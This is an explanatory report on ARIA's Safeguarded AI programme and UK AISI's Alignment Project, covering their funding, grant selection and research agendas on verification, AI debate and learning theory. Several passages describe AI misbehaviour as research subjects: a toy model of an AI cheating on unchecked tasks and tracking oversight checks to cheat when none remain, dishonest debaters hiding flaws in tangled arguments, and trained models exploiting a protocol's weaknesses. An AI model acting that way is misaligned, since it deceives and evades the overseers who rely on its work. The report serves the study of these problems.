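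Dalrymple's forecast about proof search was a good one. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications, for which models had to write programs and prove them correct. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant. Paying a new organisation to train a specialised prover would have meant competing with companies that were already improving quickly and had far more money.

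The case is weaker for the other things ARIA wanted from the award. The June 2025 call described a secure facility for containing frontier AI, and better commercial models don't provide that or a board whose only duty is to the public. ARIA also wanted an assistant fluent in the theorists' modelling language, which didn't exist yet, so no frontier model could learn it. Dalrymple's answer to the language problem was to release the toolkit as open source and let AI companies train on it. A proof checker makes a good training signal because a model has to prove its program correct for every case, not just a few test cases. This gives companies a reason to use the tools, though ARIA can't make them.

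ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, its new name for the theory, infrastructure, interface and sociotechnical work. It also widened the aim from controlling physical systems such as power grids to verifying software, hardware and groups of AI agents. For the infrastructure, ARIA wants a database that many AI agents can use at once and that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so its theorems would be true as long as the checker and its axioms are sound. People would spend their time reviewing the specifications and assumptions.

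### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA next cancelled the second phase of the applications strand. In the first phase, teams had been studying where a safeguarded AI might be useful. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The plan for the second phase, in July 2026, was to choose two to four areas and build a product for each. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few.

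ARIA had originally wanted to show governments and companies a safer way to release powerful AI, by keeping the general-purpose system behind a gatekeeper. This strategy assumed that developers might hold back AI with dangerous uses. By early 2026 ARIA considered that assumption false because companies were making such systems openly available, and it gave this as its reason for changing course. A demonstration on a power grid could still help run the grid, but it was unlikely to persuade companies to withdraw products they were already selling.

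Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely" and turned to making society more resilient to AI. The first target was cybersecurity, where AI was already helping attackers. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the American defence programme that put formally verified software into a helicopter. ARIA doesn't say whether her appointment influenced the choice of cybersecurity, and Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall as the toolkit's first demonstration when she was still the incoming chief executive.

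ARIA opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 with £20 million. It expected to fund three to six teams to build verified software, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent team to attack it, at £2 million to £3 million. The attackers look for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and verifying, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

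One building team can cost about as much as the first year of all the theory projects combined. ARIA expected each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, more than the average theory project would have received for a year.

ARIA is betting that AI can make software verification many times faster. It wants production-grade software from teams of two to four people, but by its own figures, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, four people working for 15 months would verify about 1,700 lines.

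By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned for the whole call. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In November ARIA was still taking applications from building teams, which it planned to review in quarterly batches. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

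The sums ARIA has announced now exceed the £59 million it still gives as the programme's total. The original plans for theory, infrastructure and sociotechnical work come to £23 million. Adding the £18 million moved to tooling and the £20 million for cybersecurity makes £61 million, before counting the first round of applications projects. Either some strands are spending less than ARIA announced or some money is counted twice, so theory's actual share could differ from the planned 9 per cent. It would be higher if theorists got part of the £18 million, but ARIA hasn't published how it divided that money. When Ammann took over, ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of existing tooling projects would stay the same.

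The turn to cybersecurity probably matters more to theorists than the budget does. Ordinary software moves between discrete states under exact rules, and engineers can already verify it with tools such as Dafny and Lean. In its theory call, ARIA asked for mathematics that could also handle continuous change, several players and unknown probabilities. ARIA still wants to extend verification to such systems and lists energy, transport and medical devices among later applications. But the programme ends in December 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another applications call that year. The more unusual theory may not get a serious practical test before the funding ends.

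### What the theory strand has produced

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) deals directly with the circular reasoning between the battery and the power grid. It gives general conditions under which proofs about the parts of a system combine into a proof about the whole. Capucci and Myers both hold theory grants and credit ARIA in the paper.

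They start with a machine that has a state s and receives an input i. Its next state is u(s, i) and its output is v(s). Three statements go with it: φ is true of safe states, α of inputs that the machine can tolerate, and γ of outputs that it promises to produce. The machine has a certificate if, for every state and input,

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))
φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

The first line means that a safe machine given a tolerable input stays safe, and the second means that a safe machine meets its guarantee. The wiring between machines also needs a certificate, which shows that the guarantees of the machines and of the outside world together imply all the machines' assumptions. If every machine and the wiring pass, the combined system passes too.

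The argument for the battery and the grid is not circular because each output depends only on the current state. Suppose both start in safe states, with the battery cool and the grid's demand moderate. Each then gives the other a tolerable input, so both are safe at the next step, and the same argument applies again.

Capucci and Myers also extend the idea to systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its resting point. It is zero there and positive everywhere else, and if it always falls, the system settles down. Connected systems disturb each other, so the proof has to show that the disturbances don't outweigh the settling. Suppose V is the battery's Lyapunov function, W is the grid's, and each pushes the other up by half its own value:

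dV/dt ≤ −V + ½W
dW/dt ≤ −W + ½V

Adding the lines gives

d(V + W)/dt ≤ −½(V + W)

so the total shrinks and the pair is stable. If each pushed the other up by twice its own value, the bound on the right would be +(V + W), and the total could grow without limit even though each system is stable alone. In the paper's framework, each connection adds to a quantity called slack, and the proof of stability survives only if the total slack stays small enough. Here the slack is ½ in the first case and 2 in the second, and it has to stay below 1.

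This answers part of the question from ARIA's first workshop about whether proofs for parts can be combined. The basic rule covers safety, and the framework allows both random and deterministic transitions. The continuous version covers stability, but it needed a separate construction because the paper's general method didn't fit it. Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work and hope to extend the framework to supermartingale certificates like Giacobbe's. They thank Giacobbe and another grantee, David Corfield, for discussions, so grantees were evidently learning from one another, as ARIA had hoped.

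Other work related to the programme is harder to credit to the theory money. The reading list in ARIA's 2026 thesis includes CatColab, a Topos Institute tool for building formal models collaboratively. Myers works at Topos, but the listing isn't evidence that ARIA paid for the tool. The list also includes a paper on neural Lyapunov functions by two of the grantees, Abate and Giacobbe, which appeared in 2021, three years before the theory call.

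ARIA mainly asked the theorists for the single reference definition of the languages. In June 2025 it scheduled the handover of the full specification for September 2026, leaving the software teams about a year to implement it. In May 2026 ARIA still described the definition as an aim, and in late September its project page called it the "intended output". There is no sign that the definition has appeared. ARIA can publish separate results such as Capucci and Myers's without it, but the software teams need it to know which language to build.

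A late definition would leave the toolkit's developers less time before the programme ends. Under the 2025 schedule, they would finish in August or September 2027 and hand their code to the winner of the machine-learning award to maintain. ARIA cancelled that award, and its 2026 thesis lists who will maintain the toolkit as an open question.

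## Who pays for the UK Alignment Project and how it chose 60 grants

ARIA is the only funder of Safeguarded AI, so a handful of its staff could end an £18 million competition. UK AISI's Alignment Project, by contrast, depends on partners. It launched on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and more than £15 million. Six more partners joined in February 2026, bringing total funding to £27 million.

| Type of backer | From July 2025 | From February 2026 |
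|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | UK AISI, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

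OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. UK AISI announced another £6.4 million at the same time but didn't break it down. Canada pledged C$1 million, which its safety institute pays through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It isn't clear whether the £15 million included those credits.

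Backers fund some projects separately, so a theorist's time and budget depend partly on which backer pays. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR funds four Canadian projects at C$165,000 each (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second. CIFAR's C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of the four. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the programme in general.

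### Money from AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell the kind of system the grantees study, so they have an interest in which risks look serious and which look solved. The rules could also let them influence which projects get grants, because each funder can score full proposals by its own criteria. UK AISI's guidance to applicants doesn't list those criteria.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could win. This is plausible because UK AISI had planned to decide by 19 November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. At the programme's average grant, £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects, probably ones that the reviewers liked but couldn't otherwise fund. Anthropic had joined before applications opened. Its co-founder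 Jack Clark welcomed the project at the launch but didn't discuss how it would choose grants.

OpenAI's reasons for funding outside researchers favor theoretical work. The company thinks AI developers are best placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of work. It wants independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", including ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling as expected. Agent theory fits that description well. But if OpenAI really did stay out of the selection, its interest in such ideas didn't help those proposals win grants.

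Developers also have links to the project's seven-member advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and the process it describes does not involve the advisers in scoring. It would still be useful to know which decisions, if any, people stepped aside from, and who they were.

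Two members of the advisory board, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project specifically for seeking provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason was that a solution has to hold up against "optimization pressure", meaning an AI that searches hard for ways around it.

Press criticism was mostly about scale and motive. Quinn's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* called £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously the companies and even the UK government were taking the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, so its grant came to about $9 for every $1 million of that valuation. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also linked the pledges to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control of the technology it relies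 on.

Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had similarly said at the launch that alignment was under-resourced and its progress too slow. Still, £27 million is a lot for this field, about three times what Transformer estimated Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send an expression of interest. They could write up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on deliverables and a timetable, and 200 on the budget, and could list five earlier pieces of relevant work. After checking eligibility, UK AISI passed the forms to its Research Sponsors, the staff researchers who would later help shortlisted applicants.

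UK AISI set aside one week for this stage. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which at full length would have come to almost a million words. If the reviewers kept to the timetable, they can't have spent long on each application, which puts theory that starts from unfamiliar definitions at a disadvantage.

An application had to pass all five criteria:

- Relevance: the problem is well defined and fits the programme's aims, preferably its published research priorities.
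- Feasibility: the objectives are clear, and the team could realistically meet them with the time and money requested.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond incremental improvement.
- Actionability: the project has tangible outputs and a route to use, with some thought for what industry or regulators need.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and the budget is reasonable.

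Applicants had to pass every test, so a brilliant score on one couldn't make up for a weak score on another. If a proposal has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of the five tests, it has a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of passing them all. If its chance on actionability alone drops to 50 per cent, the overall figure falls to 33 per cent. A theorem about agents in general could easily do poorly on actionability, because its author may not know who would use it.

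UK AISI tried to reassure theorists by telling applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and that a research paper was an acceptable deliverable. When asked which criteria mattered most, it said that reviewers judged the short applications as a whole, and that those showing relevance, feasibility and practical impact were most likely to get through. This approach still favours work with a visible use, though it seems more flexible than five separate tests.

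Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with a Research Sponsor. The sponsor could suggest changes to the scope, methods and budget, and checked the proposal before the applicant submitted it. This support probably helped economists and physicists who had never written about AI safety. It also gave UK AISI's researchers a chance to move projects towards problems they cared about.

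UK AISI barred sponsors from the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the temptation to argue for a proposal they had helped write.

UK AISI shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more applications, at most 12.6 per cent. It funded 60 of the 101, or 59 per cent, so the overall success rate was at most 7.5 per cent. At least 94 per cent of the rejections came in the first stage, before the independent panel reviewed any applications. The panel could stop sponsors from pushing through a favourite, but it couldn't consider good ideas that they had missed in the first stage.

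The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the mean grant was £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. If the total includes the full £5 million of AWS credits, the mean cash grant was about £367,000. Either figure is more than twice the £159,000 that an average ARIA theory project would have received for its first year, though many Alignment Project grants probably last more than a year.

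### Which fields won

UK AISI published a list of the awardees with its February announcement and described three of the projects. Universities and other backers have described more. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E), covers two. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) announced another, which pays for five people to work full time for two years. Together with CIFAR's four, that makes ten projects with descriptions.

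| Field | Lead | Subject | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and game theory | Bergemann and Morris | Incentives and information for AI systems | Theory |
| Economics and game theory | Zhijing Jin | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Theory |
| Statistics and learning theory | Benjamin Van Roy | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Theory |
| Statistics and learning theory | John Duchi | The data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Theory |
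| Statistics and learning theory | Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training after release can be trusted | Theory |
| Statistics and learning theory | Bei Jiang | Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Mixed |
| Physics | Silverstein and Ganguli | Predictable training | Mixed |
| Physics | Yonatan Kahn | Simulated particle-physics data for testing theories of learning | Mixed |
| Machine learning | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Whether models notice that someone is testing them | Experiment |
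| Machine learning | LawZero | Scientist AI, a system designed to be safe | Engineering |

Half of these ten projects look mainly theoretical from their short descriptions, but the ten are not representative of the 60. UK AISI picked its three to show the programme's range, and CIFAR could fund only Canadian work. The table also has no projects from cognitive science, which UK AISI lists among the funded fields.

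Mathematicians and statisticians can contribute to a programme like this without a theory of agents. Jiang's project, for example, concerns failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a standard rule puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with no assumption about the model's goals. Ten thousand clean tests can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use.

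Learning theorists often work with data much simpler than real data, which is the problem Kahn addresses. Particle-physics simulators produce complicated data from parameters that researchers set, so the researchers can check whether a network has learned those parameters or only something that predicts well.

Van Roy's project comes closest of the ten to addressing the general question of how an AI develops bad goals. It aims to develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk.

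### Incentives for an AI that can forget

Bergemann and Morris use both mechanism design, which means choosing the rules, and information design, which means keeping the rules fixed and choosing what each party knows. One part of their project models how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow, and the other part concerns memory.

A toy example (not one of theirs) shows how information can do the work of enforcement. Suppose an AI gains 1 by cheating on a task that nobody checks and loses 3 by cheating on a task that somebody does. Its overseers can afford to check 20 tasks in every 100. If the AI knows this but not which tasks they will check, cheating is worth

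0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20

per task, so it cheats on all 100. Now the overseers truthfully tell it that they won't check 25 particular tasks. It cheats on those. But they check 20 of the other 75, or 26.7 per cent, and there cheating is worth

0.733 × 1 − 0.267 × 3 = −0.07

so the AI behaves. The overseers have cut cheating from 100 tasks to 25 without a single extra check, just by telling the AI more.

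This can fail if the AI learns after each task whether anyone checked it and remembers the result. It can then count the checks, and it cheats on every task after the twentieth check because no more will follow. If the overseers erase its memory after every task, it can't track how many checks remain, and the risk of being caught stays at 26.7 per cent.

The example assumes that the AI has stable preferences and weighs its risks correctly. Such a project can produce useful rules without settling whether a trained network has goals, as long as real systems respond to incentives roughly as the model predicts.

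### Making training predictable

Ordinary training is a bit like a ball rolling downhill with friction, where the ball's position represents the model's internal numbers and its height represents the model's error. The valley where the ball stops depends on where it started and on chance. Energy Conserving Descent, which G. Bruno De Luca developed with Silverstein, in effect removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving. If it wanders widely enough, physicists can calculate how much of its time it will spend in each region.

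Silverstein and Ganguli will also test a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them item by item and adding the results. Rotating both lists by the same angle changes the numbers but not the sum. For example, (1, 0) with (1, 0) gives 1, and so does (0, 1) with (0, 1). Training can therefore move through many settings that behave identically. The "symmetry breaking" in the project's title means removing this redundancy, and the researchers want to know whether their change makes training settle faster.

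They then plan to see whether they can use these predictions to steer training towards a complex solution that is aligned and away from a simpler one that isn't. Even knowing the exact distribution over solutions wouldn't show which ones are aligned, so they would need a separate way to identify those. The theory could still let them calculate the odds of a bad result, which isn't possible with current optimisers.

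### The missing second round

In February 2026 UK AISI promised to open a second round that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* gave the same date in March. By August UK AISI had changed the project's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and there has been no sign since of a replacement call for alignment research.

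A lack of money may be part of the explanation. UK AISI says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round, which is all the coalition had announced, and OpenAI had given its share for that round. A second round would have needed new pledges. But UK AISI presumably knew this in February, so either it expected money that didn't arrive or its plans changed for some other reason.

UK AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in a later round. It gave no individual feedback to the 700 or so applicants it rejected in the first stage, so a theorist among them can't tell whether the reviewers doubted the mathematics or just couldn't see a use for it.

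## The theory problems the Alignment Project asked researchers to solve

Before researchers applied, UK AISI described in some detail the problems it wanted solved. It published *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* within days of the July 2025 launch. The agenda sorts the problems by academic discipline, so that an economist or a mathematician can easily find those in their own field. Its eleven areas run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training methods and AI control. AI control covers practical ways to stop a system from causing a catastrophe even if it tries to, such as limiting what it can do and having other models monitor it.

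The Alignment Project deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. This makes sense for a funder with £15 million, because money for a neglected subject is more likely to pay for work that wouldn't happen otherwise. It also means that the agenda doesn't rank areas by their importance to safety. The length of each list of problems doesn't indicate importance either. The Alignment Project explained that some lists were longer because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects, which is why so many of the questions are about debate. Applicants could propose something else, but reviewers preferred work that fitted the published priorities, so a problem from the agenda was probably the safer choice.

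### Debate before a limited judge

Much of the complexity theory in the agenda builds on a game that Irving helped to invent at OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving and his colleagues hoped that this would favour honesty because lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which they treated as a claim to test by experiment.

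A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are good enough, each has already used its best objection, so the judge can ignore the rest.

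To find out what such a judge could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can compute without limit. Working alone, the judge can answer only the questions that computer scientists call P. If one AI can offer a proof, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. If a second AI can reply, the answer is yes when the first has a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, the condition for a yes becomes

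there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … the judge accepts

A polynomial number of turns is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The rules require it to split the range in half and give a count for each half, so it claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Its opponent knows that 11 and 13 are the only primes in the upper half and challenges that count. The first debater then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the opponent challenges the second count. After two more splits, the first debater is left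 claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has only had to check that the counts add up at each of the four splits and that one number is not prime. For a range of about a trillion numbers, the debate would take only forty splits.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's location, output and two inputs. For a circuit with 2^20 (about a million) gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. They proved that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's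 length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no debate can let the judge read much less than that.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) called its complexity results "analogies only", since nobody expects a trained model to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results suggest that a weak judge need not limit a strong AI. But they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that turned out to be very important.

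### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater has to know which half contains the lie. For numbers of n bits, the best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of took roughly 2^(n/2) steps. A real AI facing a 200-bit range would need about 2^100 steps, so it could be sure that its opponent was lying without being able to locate the lie.

Irving recalled in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes came across this problem at OpenAI in experiments with human debaters. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen them. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest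 debater could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

A cleaner version uses factoring. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that the claim is false for one of the ranges, but neither knows which. If the honest debater has to challenge one range, it can only guess.

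In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) got around this problem with a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work even if the liar does exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how every part works and why, and avoiding that work was the attraction of debate.

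### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed what the honest side has to do. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and either bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. Before the final round, the prover wins a bet if the estimator's next set of probabilities implies a higher or lower probability for the chosen subclaim, as the prover predicted. In the final round, the human's verdict settles the bet.

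Suppose the prover claims that x is prime and splits the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator knows from the quick test that x isn't prime, so it gives the main claim a probability near zero. It gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being empty. If the prover bets that this is too low for some range, and the judge could check that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time:

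0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The opposite bet also averages zero. The prover gets a separate reward at the start if its claim agrees with the estimator's first estimate, but a prover that lies about x is unlikely to get it. So the prover gains nothing by confusing the estimator if the prover is just as confused itself.

An honest prover can collect the initial reward. If a dishonest estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it has to keep its later probabilities consistent with that error or lose a bet. Eventually it either gives inconsistent probabilities or is checked against the human's judgment. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover's win at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

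The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly itself and that the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

When three pieces of evidence all hold and a conclusion needs at least two of them, it fails only if there are errors in two or more. The expected number of errors is at most 3ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 1.5ε, and ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion needs all three, any single error makes it fail, and ρ is 3. In general, an argument that needs all of its q steps has a ρ of q. Arguments from many studies or witnesses therefore do better on this measure than mathematical proofs, which need every step.

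The difference grows quickly with depth. If a debate has three subclaims at each level and ten levels, an opponent that challenges subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 3^10, or 59,049, debates. If ρ is 1.5, a useful training signal requires on the order of 1.5^10, or about 58, debates. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol will tend to reject it, which is safe but makes debate less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof assistants for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the fuzzier parts.

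The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This term is 1,536 for three subclaims but about 11 billion for ten, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers to all the subclaims, which could take exponential time to compute. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks researchers to reduce the computing power the estimator needs or prove that this is impossible. It also asks them to prove that the exponential-time construction is necessary or find a counterexample.

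Another of its questions was whether the paper's definition of stability was the right one. It was not, and it led to a mistake in the main theorem of the earlier version. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and joined the paper as authors. The July 2026 version limits the error in each subclaim separately, whereas the old definition used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims. Anyone working from the original agenda would therefore benefit from checking which definition a problem uses.

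Stable arguments are easiest to find when there are several independent pieces of evidence, but it is hard to tell whether evidence is independent. If three witnesses are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three are repeating the same rumour, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the worst case, where exactly two witnesses are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is wrong 15 per cent of the time, more often than a single witness. UK AISI asks how to recognise independence in fields such as engineering and science, and whether debate could help do so. Human judges make this harder because they tend to share biases, and a prover could steer the debate towards questions they reliably get wrong.

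The first attempt to train models with the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator from a one-billion-parameter language model, using questions about long passages of text. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that model size was only part of the problem, and that the training method doesn't reliably lead to the honest strategy even when the rules reward it. This is a concern because the theorem only describes what happens once both sides play well and doesn't show that training will get them there. But a model this small probably can't answer all its own subclaims, so the experiment may have violated one of the theorem's assumptions. In the 2026 interview, Irving still said there was no good solution to tangled arguments.

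### What the training data leave open

Whether training reaches the honest strategy is a question for learning theory. So is what a model will do in situations that its training didn't cover, since any set of examples leaves this partly open. Suppose a model sees four examples, in which 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 3. The rule f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

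because the extra term is zero at all four points. For an input of 4, f gives 4 and g gives 28. More examples would rule out g, but infinitely many other rules would still fit.

The rule a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences built into the way people train it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the training data among the sources of these biases. The people training a model may be unable to tell whether it behaves well everywhere or only during training. Milder versions of this problem have already happened. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Sparrow, a DeepMind model, had learned not to give racist answers to factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the team also trained it to write poetry.

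A good theory of training would predict such results before anyone paid for the full training run. UK AISI compares the possible outcomes to phases, like those of water, and asks for a map of the conditions that lead to each. People can describe water with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking every molecule, and a few quantities might also describe a network with billions of parameters. With such a theory, engineers could predict when a model is likely to start scheming, or which schedule of learning rates (the size of each training step) would make harmful behaviour more likely. They could also learn whether there are critical periods, after which a trait becomes hard to change. Engineers can't yet fully explain even why some standard batch sizes and learning rates work better than others.

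UK AISI suggests tracking quantities such as the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The coefficient, λ, describes how the loss, or error, behaves near the setting that training has reached. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

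For a model with two parameters, a and b, suppose the loss is

(a − 1)² + (b − 2)²

The nearly perfect settings form a disc with area πε. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the disc 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. Now suppose the model uses only the sum of its parameters, and the loss is

(a + b − 3)²

Every setting on a line is now perfect, and the nearly perfect ones form a strip along it. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the strip only 10 times narrower, and λ is ½. Both models have two parameters, but the second behaves as if it had one. A low coefficient therefore means a simple solution, in that it requires few parameters to have exact values.

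This matters because it can predict sudden changes. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it fits the data, prefers the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 169 and the complicated one 395, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 1,092 and 961, and the preference has switched. Engineers don't train neural networks this way, so how far the prediction carries over is a matter for research. UK AISI asks whether changes in the coefficient can predict changes in a model's abilities or honesty.

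Even if they can, the coefficient measures complexity and doesn't show which solution is honest. In 2026 Irving and other members of UK AISI's alignment team founded the non-profit Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory. (The departures from UK AISI may be part of why it dropped the second round of the Alignment Project.) Resolution's founders expect singular learning theory to help show when to intervene in training, and methods such as debate to show which behaviour to reward.

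### Paying a worker who might do anything

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* takes one of its problems from a 2015 paper by the economist Gabriel Carroll. In that paper, an employer wants to hire a worker but doesn't know everything the worker could do. Carroll showed that the contract with the best guaranteed result for the employer pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

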